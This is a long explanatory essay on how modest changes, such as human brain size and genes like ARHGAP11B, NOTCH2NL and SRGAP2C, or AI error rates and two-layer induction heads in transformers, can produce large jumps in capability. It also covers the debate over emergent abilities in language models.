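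Brain size is also limited by birth, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky accepts that this could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would be very useful. But he doubts that humans are right at the limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived.

### Brain size among living people and fossil relatives

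In 2013 Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ among living people at around 0.3. If that figure is roughly right, brain size accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores (0.3 squared), and someone whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 4 or 5 points above average. Brain size might not cause even this small difference, because good nutrition or freedom from parasites in childhood could improve both brain growth and test scores. Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation within families, where children share much of their upbringing. That result doesn't rule out an effect, but it is a reason not to treat the raw correlation as causal.

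Larger human brains may not have more neurons. Among the five women in Goriely's comparison, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had about 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had about 63 billion. Five brains are too few to settle the matter, but Herculano-Houzel reports a similar lack of correlation in preliminary data on rats. If this is right, differences among people are a poor model for the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which does involve a large increase in neurons. Still, as Yudkowsky observes, a brain 25 per cent larger does not automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large.

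Fossil species show larger differences in brain size, but their abilities can't be tested. The *In the Light of Evolution* chapter estimates that *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus* had 27 to 35 billion neurons, about the same as living chimpanzees and gorillas. It estimates 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier species, which overlaps with the range for modern humans. These estimates apply the primate rule to skull volumes, so they would miss any change in how densely neurons were packed.

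Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now. If so, a modern-sized brain was not enough by itself to produce modern technology, although it was not enough for early *Homo sapiens* either. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Archaeologists found stone tools with its remains. If it made them, as seems likely, then at least some of what separates humans from chimpanzees did not require a larger brain.

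### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Yudkowsky tries to get around the lack of test scores by treating evolution as an investor. Whatever energy the brain uses is not available to the immune system or the muscles. His argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection tends to balance spending on different organs, so that a little more energy brings about the same gain in fitness (roughly, surviving offspring) wherever it goes.
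2. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20.
3. If more thinking would hardly improve fitness, or more neurons would hardly improve thinking, the body does best to spend the saving elsewhere. The brain shrinks.
4. Over human evolution, algorithms improved but brains grew about fourfold.
5. So better algorithms must have raised the return on additional brain tissue, and neither kind of return can have been diminishing sharply.

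Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

The logic works, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a brain of size *S* with algorithms of quality *A* produces cognition worth *A* × *S*^*b*, and that each unit of size costs *c*. Fitness is then *A* × *S*^*b* − *cS*. If *b* is between zero and one, each addition to the brain helps less than the one before, and the best size is

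*S* = (*bA*/*c*)^(1/(1 − *b*)).

Better algorithms make the best brain size larger for any such *b*, even one as low as 0.1. At that value, algorithms about 3.5 times as good would make a fourfold larger brain worthwhile, but the extra size would improve cognition by only 15 per cent (4^0.1 is about 1.15). Brain growth on this scale is therefore compatible with very poor cognitive returns on size, and rules out only returns that fall off even more steeply. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument shows the direction of the effect but very little about its magnitude.

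The best brain size in the equation also rises fourfold if the algorithms stay the same and the cost of brain tissue, *c*, falls by a factor of 3.5. Cooking would have lowered *c* by making energy easier to obtain, so it might explain at least part of the growth.

Greater cognitive ability also doesn't always bring greater fitness, as Yudkowsky himself points out. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child. Conversely, if people compete with one another for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than a rival could bring many more offspring while adding little to what anyone can do. Strong selection for larger brains would then be poor evidence of large gains in capability.

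Brains may even evolve to be larger for reasons unrelated to thinking. One hypothesis is that whales' brains became large to keep warm when the oceans cooled, since a body loses heat about 90 times faster in water than in air. In support of this, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that many of the whale brain's non-neuronal cells contain proteins thought to produce heat. Even if human brains didn't grow for warmth, their increase in size shows only that larger brains had some advantage, and other evidence has to show that the advantage was better thinking.

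The argument also depends on the algorithms having improved, which Yudkowsky infers from how long human evolution took. We can't test this inference by counting neurons, because two brains with the same number of neurons may be wired differently.

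## Genetic and structural changes in the human brain

Geneticists compare human DNA with that of other apes to find changes that cell counts don't show. Differences are easy to find, but most probably do nothing, and the few that affect the brain look much like the rest.

### How much of the DNA differs

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. A human genome, one full set of DNA, has about three billion bases. The familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees differ by about 1 per cent comes from lining up the stretches that clearly match and counting the single bases that differ. The first chimpanzee genome paper, published in 2005, put the difference at 1.23 per cent. *MUMmer4*, which describes a program for aligning genomes, reports 1.93 per cent. Its alignment covered 2.8 billion bases, against 2.4 billion in the 2005 paper, and the count may have included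 more small insertions and deletions.

This method leaves out DNA that has no clear match in the other species. Until recently nobody could count this DNA properly, because the ape genomes had gaps wherever the sequence was very repetitive. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues filled nearly all of these gaps for six ape species in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025). In their comparisons, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome did not align one to one. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), a Panda's Thumb blog post about the same data, puts the total difference between humans and chimpanzees at 13.3 to 14.9 per cent.

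The post explains the discrepancy with a stretch of 60 bases in which one mutation has changed a single base and another has inserted nine. Counting mutations gives 2 in 60, or 3.3 per cent, while counting affected bases gives 10 in 60, or 16.7 per cent. The first count is better for working out how closely two species are related, and the second for measuring how much DNA one has that the other lacks.

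Neither count measures how differently two animals function. If gaps are included, the genomes of two chimpanzees can differ by 8.8 per cent and those of two gorillas by as much as 13.8, while the gaps between humans and chimpanzees come to 13.3. Yet two gorillas are clearly closer in ability than a human and a chimpanzee. Much of the genetic variation is in repetitive DNA, and Yoo and colleagues warn that part of the gap figure reflects the difficulty of aligning repeats.

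The percentage difference between two genomes is a poor guide to its effects because a few bases matter far more than others. A difference of 1.2 per cent over three billion bases is about 36 million bases. Most of these probably have no effect on the brain, but one change in the right gene could alter how many neurons an animal grows. A change in a regulatory region, which controls when and where genes are active, can affect many genes at once. So neither the 1 per cent figure nor the 15 per cent figure is evidence of how large the changes to the human brain were.

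Duplicated genes are especially promising to study because the original can keep its function while the copy changes. Yoo and colleagues estimate that slightly more than 1,000 genes have appeared, duplicated or disappeared in other apes relative to humans. Several of the best-studied candidates for a role in human brain evolution are duplicates that only humans have.

### ARHGAP11B and the supply of neurons

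Most cortical neurons form before birth from progenitor cells. A progenitor can divide into two more progenitors or start producing neurons. If every progenitor divided into two one extra time before producing neurons, the final number of neurons could double. The human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, equivalent to about 1.3 extra doublings. Real progenitors don't divide in step, but a slight change in their timing or behaviour could still produce a much larger brain.

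The gene ARHGAP11B appeared about five million years ago, when a mutation duplicated part of an older gene, ARHGAP11A. At first, the copy did not increase the number of progenitor cells. *The Gliocentric Brain* attributes its ability to do so to a later change in a single base, from C to G. It also reports that Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups, had the gene, so its presence can't explain any difference between them and modern humans.

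ARHGAP11B acts on basal progenitors, the main source of neurons in the developing cortex. In mice, about 90 per cent of these progenitors have little capacity to multiply. In primates, about half are a more prolific type called basal radial glia, according to *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator*.

*Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño et al., 2022) used organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, because researchers can't normally obtain fetal chimpanzee brains. The team injected DNA containing ARHGAP11B into chimpanzee organoids that were about eight weeks old and used electrical pulses to get it into the progenitors. Two days later, the share of basal progenitors among the treated cells and their offspring was twice as high as in controls,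 an increase of about ten percentage points. When the team blocked the gene's effect in human organoids, the number of basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

The effect worked in both directions, which is strong evidence that ARHGAP11B helps maintain the human supply of progenitors. It doesn't show that the gene accounts for the whole difference in neuron number. The organoids were only a few millimetres wide, most of the data came from one human and one chimpanzee cell line, and the added gene was permanently switched on instead of normally regulated.

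*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that adding the human-specific gene ARHGAP11B to mouse embryos increased basal progenitors and, in half of cases, produced folds in the normally smooth cortex. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that neuron production lasted longer in ferrets with the gene. Marmoset fetuses with the gene under its own human control region had a larger, folded cortex with more neurons in its upper layers.

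One line of mice kept the larger cortex into adulthood and, according to Fischer and colleagues, also had greater cognitive ability. This result concerns cognition as well as cell counts, but doing better on tests designed for mice is a much smaller gain than learning language or algebra. The marmoset study examined only fetuses, so it could not test behaviour.

### NOTCH2NL and evidence from people

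The NOTCH2NL genes are partial copies of NOTCH2, an old gene that helps cells communicate. These copies make progenitors renew themselves for longer before turning into neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes an experiment in which removing two of the genes from human organoids made neurons form too early.

*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) uses complete genomes to trace how the human NOTCH2NL genes arose. It reports 26 NOTCH2NL-like copies in other apes, none of which seems able to make a stable protein. The human versions probably can because they have lost four bases near the end of the gene. The protein-coding copies emerged between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago.

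Humans usually have three working versions, called A, B and C. Real and colleagues examined 69 human genome sequences, each representing one of the two sets of chromosomes a person carries. All 69 had version A, but in 23 a copy of A had replaced B, and four had lost C. The proteins differ by only a few amino acids, their building blocks, so one version may be able to substitute for another.

These genes also interact with others, which makes it hard to judge them one at a time. In experiments on mouse tissue and chimpanzee organoids, *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* found that NOTCH2NLB enlarged the pool of early progenitors, while the neighbouring gene NBPF14 caused their offspring to become basal progenitors. NBPF14 alone could deplete the early pool, but the two genes together increased the number of basal progenitors while maintaining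 that pool.

People who are missing a stretch of chromosome 1 called 1q21.1, or have an extra copy of it, provide the closest thing to a human experiment. NOTCH2NL genes lie in or next to this stretch. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports unusually small heads in 72 per cent of people with a deletion and unusually large heads in 42 per cent of people with a duplication. *1q21.1 distal copy number variants are associated with cerebral and cognitive alterations* reports that cortical area also increased with the number of copies. But people with duplications did worse on cognitive tests than people with neither a duplication nor a deletion, though better than people with deletions.

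That result is evidence against assuming that a gene for a larger cortex must also be a gene for greater intelligence. It doesn't isolate the effect of NOTCH2NL, since the duplicated stretch contains other genes, and an abrupt duplication today may be more disruptive than a gradual change to which evolution could adapt. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* argues that later mutations lowered the amount of protein the genes make, so more protein may not always have been better.

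No experiment has yet shown that any of these genes improves human cognition. An effect on cell number or wiring in a mouse or an organoid makes a benefit plausible, but does not show whether it exists or how large it would be.

### SRGAP2C and slow development

SRGAP2C affects the connections between neurons more than the number of neurons. It is a partial duplicate of SRGAP2, a gene that helps synapses mature, and probably arose between two and three million years ago, before most of the growth in human brain size. Its protein binds to the original gene's protein and blocks it. When researchers added SRGAP2C to mouse neurons, they formed synapses more densely, but the synapses took longer to mature.

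In 2021 the neuroscientist Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that the extra connections to neurons in the upper cortex of mice with SRGAP2C came from other cortical neurons, both nearby and distant. The mice were also better at learning to tell sensations apart in a task that depends on the cortex. As with ARHGAP11B, one human gene improved the performance of mice on a particular test.

Pierre Vanderhaeghen's laboratory in Belgium transplanted human neurons into mouse brains, where they continued to mature at their slow human pace. When the researchers reduced the activity of SRGAP2C and its sister gene SRGAP2B, the neurons' synapses developed much faster. These genes therefore seem necessary for the slow pace, at least in a mouse brain.

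Human brain development is slow at several stages. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that humans produce cortical neurons for longer before birth than other primates do. Synapse-building genes in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, are most active within the first year of life in chimpanzees but only at around age five in humans. The fatty insulation around nerve fibres reaches roughly adult levels at sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues to build up after adolescence in humans.

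Slow development may give experience more time to shape the brain's connections. That could be a considerable advantage for a child surrounded by people with a lot to teach, but much less useful to an animal with little to learn from others. Slow development might also be partly a side effect of growing a larger brain. Comparing humans with just one other species can't separate these explanations, because humans have larger brains, longer childhoods and more to learn.

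### TKTL1 and fast-changing regulatory regions

The gene TKTL1 may have contributed to brain differences between modern humans and Neanderthals, rather than between humans and chimpanzees. Most modern humans have a version of its protein that differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. In 2022 a team including Wieland Huttner, who also worked on the ARHGAP11B experiments, reported that the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia in mice and ferrets, while the Neanderthal version did not. The team proposed that modern humans therefore produced more neurons in the frontal cortex than Neanderthals did.

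The following year Alysson Muotri and two colleagues objected that some people alive today carry the supposedly Neanderthal version. Huttner's group replied that they already knew this, and that these people have no obvious cognitive deficits. They said their experiments had shown an effect on progenitors, and that any consequences for the adult brain were a separate question. That seems a fair defence of the experiments, but it leaves little support for the idea that this one change gave modern humans a decisive mental advantage.

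Larger samples of genomes can catch such cases earlier. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification* compares 20 complete genomes from humans and other apes to find regions that changed quickly in humans. It uses several human genomes to separate differences between species from differences among people.

Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during a long period of mammalian evolution, then changed quickly in humans. Many of them regulate genes, so a small change in one can make a gene more active without altering the protein that the gene encodes.

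HARE5, one of the best-studied examples, controls a gene involved in cell growth. In 2025 Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University reported that mice with the human version had a cortex about 6.5 per cent larger, with more neurons. Experiments on human and chimpanzee cells traced the human version's greater activity to four changes found only in humans. This increase in cortex size is small compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, though many such changes could add up.

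The Panda's Thumb cites evidence that gene activity in the brain differs particularly little between humans and chimpanzees, so it would be a mistake to assume that gene regulation changed greatly throughout the human brain. But that evidence is a comparison of overall activity, which could miss a brief change in a few fetal cells that permanently altered how many neurons formed.

### Long-range connections and the prefrontal cortex

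Brain scans can show differences in wiring that cell counts miss. Diffusion imaging uses the movement of water in the brain to infer the paths of nerve fibres. Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used it in 2019 to compare 57 humans with 20 chimpanzees. The connections they found only in humans mostly linked association areas, which combine information from several senses or systems, and included pathways important for language.

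This fits the idea that humans share information more effectively between parts of the brain. But diffusion imaging can't resolve individual fibres and may miss thin bundles, so a connection that appears only in humans may be too weak to detect in chimpanzees. The scans also can't show whether evolution changed the wiring plan directly or whether the connections strengthened as the cortex grew.

Researchers have long disputed whether the prefrontal cortex grew more than the rest of the human brain. Many believed it had, which would help to explain human planning and self-control. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports a 2016 study by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who found that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons are prefrontal in both humans and other primates. At that share, humans would have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons and chimpanzees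 about 0.5 billion, without any disproportionate expansion of the human prefrontal cortex.

In its press release, the university said the study put "the final nail in the coffin" of the older theory. That is too strong, because none of the seven species the study compared with humans was an ape. They were monkeys and a galago, a small nocturnal primate. The result shows that humans fit a trend across those primates, but the chimpanzee share is still an assumption.

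David Van Essen and colleagues measured volume in 2018 and reached a different conclusion. They found that the prefrontal cortex's share of grey matter, which contains most of the neuron bodies, was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, which contains the long nerve fibres, the ratio was 1.7. This is better evidence about chimpanzees, but the ratios depend on where researchers draw the prefrontal boundary.

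The disagreement is also partly about what counts as special. If the prefrontal share rises steadily with brain size across apes, humans could have a larger share than chimpanzees and still fit the trend. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this view and trace the trend to an ancestor that humans shared with other apes. If they are right, evolution didn't need to select for a larger prefrontal cortex in particular. But the extra tissue and connections might still matter a great deal for what humans can do.

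### Size against structure

Cantlon and Piantadosi, like Herculano-Houzel, think the change was mainly quantitative. In biological terms, they describe it as greater neural density in the cortex. That is hard to reconcile with Herculano-Houzel's counts, since the human cortex has fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts for a brain of its weight. Their argument is stronger if it rests on the total number of neurons and connections.

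In 2013, Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, but the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says human brains contain no extra "be very smart" module. The genetic evidence gives the supplement's claim limited support, because none of the well-studied changes builds a new brain part. But more than size changed. SRGAP2C altered the density and timing of synapses, which could affect what a brain computes.

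ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL are the best genetic evidence that brain size mattered, and SRGAP2C and the long-range connections are the best evidence that structure did. These findings don't show whether size or structure mattered more, because researchers know how the changes affect cells but not how much they contributed to human capability.

There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between brain size and better algorithms. Yudkowsky pointed out that better algorithms are worth more on a larger brain, just as an innovation that makes everything 1 per cent more efficient is worth more to a larger company. Suppose that capability is size multiplied by algorithm quality, and that both start at 1. If size rises to 2.5 and quality to 2, capability rises to 5. Increasing size first adds 1.5, but increasing it after the algorithms have improved adds 3. The same increase in size can therefore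 account for three-eighths or three-quarters of the gain, depending on which change comes first.

The most direct way to test what each change can do alone would be to enlarge a primate's cortex without changing its wiring rules, then measure how quickly the adult learned tasks such as the odd-one-out problem. If many more neurons barely improved learning, that would seriously weaken the quantitative view. But raising such an animal would be ethically fraught, and a gene that adds neurons may also alter their connections.

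People born with very small brains could provide less invasive evidence. If someone with about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee spoke in ordinary sentences, language could not require more neurons than that. Researchers would need good cognitive tests during the person's life and a neuron count after death, since head size alone is a poor measure of neuron number.

Detailed wiring maps would test the claim about algorithms more directly. Researchers could trace the synapses in matching pieces of human and chimpanzee cortex, then check whether the differences exceed what primate scaling rules predict. Large unexplained differences would support Yudkowsky's 2013 view. Finding none would make the case for size much stronger, although a map of connections could still miss differences in how synapses change with experience.

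## How a small gain in capacity can open a new class of tasks

A modest change to a brain can explain a large gap in capability only if something amplifies its effect. The comparison with nuclear fission in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* shows that a tiny change in one number can have an enormous effect, but it doesn't identify a mechanism in minds. Memory, reliability and the number of processing stages are more concrete candidates for that mechanism, and each has some mathematical support.

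### Patterns too long to hold in mind

Cantlon and Piantadosi define information capacity as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its subsystems per unit of time. They argue that no single special ability, such as grammar, can explain skills as varied as language, mathematics and complex tool use, and that children have to learn all of these skills. Greater general capacity would help with all of them. A better memory for sequences, for example, would help with both understanding a long sentence and making a tool in several steps.

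The simplest example is the sequence ABAB, which most people see as AB twice. A learner who can hold only three items in mind gets as far as ABA, which could be the start of ABAB, the start of ABAC or a complete mirror-image pattern. When the fourth item arrives, the first drops out and leaves BAB, which is just as ambiguous. The learner never has both copies of AB in mind at once, so can't compare them.

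Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this limit with a computer model that looks for short programs to generate sequences. For "abbabbabb", it might find a program that joins "a" to "bb" and repeats the result three times. A sequence has a pattern to learn if the shortest program is shorter than the sequence itself; otherwise the learner can only memorise it. They found that patterns became detectable only when the model could hold more than four or five items. The exact number depends on which operations the model starts with, because they determine which programs are short. With sequences this brief, a different set of operations could easily shift the limit.

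The limit also applies to what a learner can see at once, not to everything it can eventually learn. A learner that remembers only the previous letter could discover, after many examples, that B follows A and A follows B. It could then continue ABAB forever, but it would have to start again with CDCD because it had not learned a general rule. Primates differ in a similar way when experimenters keep switching which of two objects hides a reward. Apes learn a general strategy for handling the switches, while prosimians (primates such as lemurs) learn each new association separately.

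Many other patterns need at least four items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates four concepts, and nested pairs (AABB) differ from repeated pairs (ABAB) only when there are at least four letters. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children become able to relate four items between the ages of three and five. In their review, they also give eleven as the age for four-way relations, so the age probably depends a good deal on the task.

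Chimpanzees can recall five or six flashed numerals, so they can evidently hold more than four items. If a four-item limit separates them from humans, it must be a limit on relating items to one another. Some evidence from language fits this. In one project, a child and a bonobo used a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but struggled, as described earlier, with phrases that join two things. This suggests that the bonobo understood word order but had trouble with the number of things to combine, though the sample was only one child and one bonobo.

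The theory's main weakness is that nobody has a good general measure of information capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure because it varies with the task. They conclude that evolution doubled it in humans, yet they also cite the estimate that human memory is fifty times a baboon's. These figures describe different things, but they leave it unclear how small the supposedly small change was. Without a measure independent of test scores, "greater capacity" could come to mean only doing better on tests.

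### What theorems about memory imply for brains

Some results from computer science seem to make the case more rigorous. A "language" here is any set of strings of symbols, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise its strings, however long they are. Such a machine can easily check that a string alternates between A and B, because it needs to track little more than the last letter. But it can't check that a string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, because no fixed number of states can cover every possible count.

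Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a theorem, about 60 years old, that a machine can recognise only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input. This function grows so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it equals 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols and only 5 for one of about 4.3 billion. A very small difference in memory can therefore determine whether a machine is limited to regular languages.

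But the theorem can't put humans and chimpanzees in different classes, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. A brain has a fixed number of neurons, so its memory doesn't keep growing with the input. By this standard, a human, a chimpanzee and a laptop can all recognise only regular languages. Even a system that crossed the limit would be able to recognise only some of the more complex languages, and these need not resemble human ones.

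The finite version is more relevant to brains. A counter with *m* bits has 2^*m* states, so it can count up to 2^*m* − 1. With three bits a machine can match up to seven As with seven Bs, and with four bits it can match fifteen. Each extra bit roughly doubles the longest string the machine can match, but no new ability appears at any particular size. Humans have a fairly low limit on nested clauses, and most people struggle with "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which puts one clause inside another only twice.

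According to the space hierarchy theorem, computers with enough extra memory, relative to the length of their input, can solve more problems. By contrast, giving a second tape to a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, doesn't let it solve any new problems, but it can make some computations much faster. Architecture therefore still matters, because an animal that has to act within seconds can't use an answer that takes a year.

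### How small error rates limit long tasks

Long tasks depend on reliability as well as memory. The earlier comparison between systems that complete 69 and 693 steps half the time assumed that steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success on one step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can complete.

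| Success on one step | Longest task completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | About 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | About 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | About 693 steps | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes a 100-step task from almost hopeless to fairly routine. This jump appears only because the last column of the table fixes the length at 100 steps. No accuracy in the table marks a threshold, since halving the error rate always roughly doubles the length of task the system can manage when errors are rare.

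Some gaps between species that look total could have the same cause. In the puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees learned two-step solutions from others, but none learned the three-step one. If a chimpanzee had a 30 per cent chance of learning two steps, the formula would put its chance of learning three at 0.3^1.5, or about 16 per cent. In a group of ten, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none succeeded, even if there were no threshold at three steps.

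To see whether language models follow this rule, Sinha and colleagues gave them a simple task. Each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Even so, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If it had been 99 per cent accurate on every step, it would have stayed above 50 per cent for 68 turns. Larger models also stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first step, so a test of single steps would have missed the difference.

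Performance fell partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. The team edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record was entirely correct. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

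The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent, their error rates per step would be about 0.01 and 0.05 per cent, a difference that an ordinary test of single steps could hardly detect. These were 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than most real work. In real work, a system can often notice and fix its mistakes, which can matter as much as accuracy. A system that errs on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 690 steps, compared with 69 if it fixed none.

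Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to software tasks that people had also been timed on. If an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. The longest task it completes 80 per cent of the time should be about 32 per cent as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 per cent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success fell more slowly. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict less than 1 per cent at 12 hours, but they still completed over 20 per cent.

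In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandons the constant failure rate and accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that allows the rate to change during a task. The rate seemed to fall for AI agents, and even more steeply for people. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. For example, half the tasks might have a 1 per cent chance of failure per minute and the other half a 10 per cent chance. After 30 minutes, 74 per cent of attempts at the easier tasks would still be on course, but only 4 per cent of attempts at the harder ones. The average failure rate among the surviving attempts would have dropped from 5.5 per cent per minute to about 1.5 per cent, although the rate for each kind of task had stayed the same.

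Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. In such data, Zhao found no evidence that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on, and some evidence that it rises for five of the strongest models in an older dataset. This is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. It casts doubt on a falling failure rate but doesn't establish that the rate rises.

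### How a second layer makes copying easy

Architecture can also open a new task. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, are a clear example. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses attention heads to move information between them. Each head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and combines their information according to those weights. Heads in the same layer run at the same time, so they can't use one another's results, but heads in the next layer can.

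An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the basic rule: if the current token is A, and B came after the previous A, predict B. If a story has already mentioned "Harry Potter" and the current word is "Harry", the head predicts "Potter". The rule also works for a name the network never saw in training, because the answer is in the text.

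*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) explains how two layers can do this:

1. A head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Potter" now carries the information that it came after "Harry".
2. When the current token is "Harry", a head in the second layer finds the token that came after "Harry" and copies it.

With only one layer, "Potter" carries no record of the token before it when the head compares tokens. The head can easily find the earlier "Harry", but it copies "Harry" from there rather than "Potter".

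Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that making the single layer bigger is a very inefficient way to solve the task. Suppose Alice has a list of *k* bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least *k* bits to be sure of including the right one.

The proof turns this into an induction task. Alice's bits go in a row with a gap before each. Bob puts a question mark in the gap before the bit he wants, zeros in the other gaps, and another question mark at the end. The correct continuation is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's bits affect the answer only through a few weighted sums, which she can calculate without knowing Bob's choice. She can send him those sums, and if the transformer always gets the answer right, he can use them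 to work out his bit, so they must contain at least *k* bits of information.

The size of that message depends on the number of heads, how many numbers each head handles, and the precision of those numbers. With one layer, the product of these three has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, only the precision has to grow, and only with the logarithm of the length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the minimum size for one layer by about a thousand, but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

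The proof concerns perfect performance on every possible sequence. A one-layer network can do quite well on ordinary text by memorising common pairs of words, and a large one might solve the task exactly for short sequences. Still, a modest change in architecture here achieves what would otherwise require a huge increase in scale. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result, showing that two layers are also enough when the network must match several preceding tokens instead of one.

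Harder versions of the copying task may need more layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example string "baebcabebdea". It ends in "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so the ordinary answer is "b". In the two-hop version, the network then finds the last "b" before that one and answers with the letter after it, "c". Sanford and colleagues cite a proof, conditional on an unproven conjecture, that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of hops. If that is right, simple copying benefits only from the step from one layer to two, but further layers can keep making new tasks practical.

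Two layers make the circuit possible, but it still has to form during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer whose error suddenly fell to almost zero just as the circuit formed. To check which layer produced the answers, the researchers blocked the first layer's direct route to the output. Accuracy dropped only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so the second layer was producing them.

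### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about how often large language models gain abilities suddenly. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, are emergent, meaning that smaller models do no better than chance and performance rises sharply once models pass a certain scale. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps might come from the choice of metric.

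The objection rests on much the same arithmetic that applies to long tasks. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model with 50 per cent accuracy per token would get 0.1 per cent of answers right, and would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. At 80 per cent accuracy it would get 11 per cent right, and at 99 per cent it would get 90 per cent right. A graph of complete answers would rise sharply from near zero, even though token accuracy had improved steadily.

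*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether such an ability should still count as emergent. That depends on what partial success is worth. A computer program with one fatal error may be useless until someone fixes it, but a translation with one wrong word is often nearly as good as a perfect one. The program's user therefore sees a real jump in usefulness, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

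Some jumps also remain when researchers use finer metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predicted text in training and found a tipping point that remained even with continuous metrics. It also quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute apparently emergent abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. This may still leave the sudden jumps unexplained, since models learn from the prompt partly through induction heads, which can also form suddenly.

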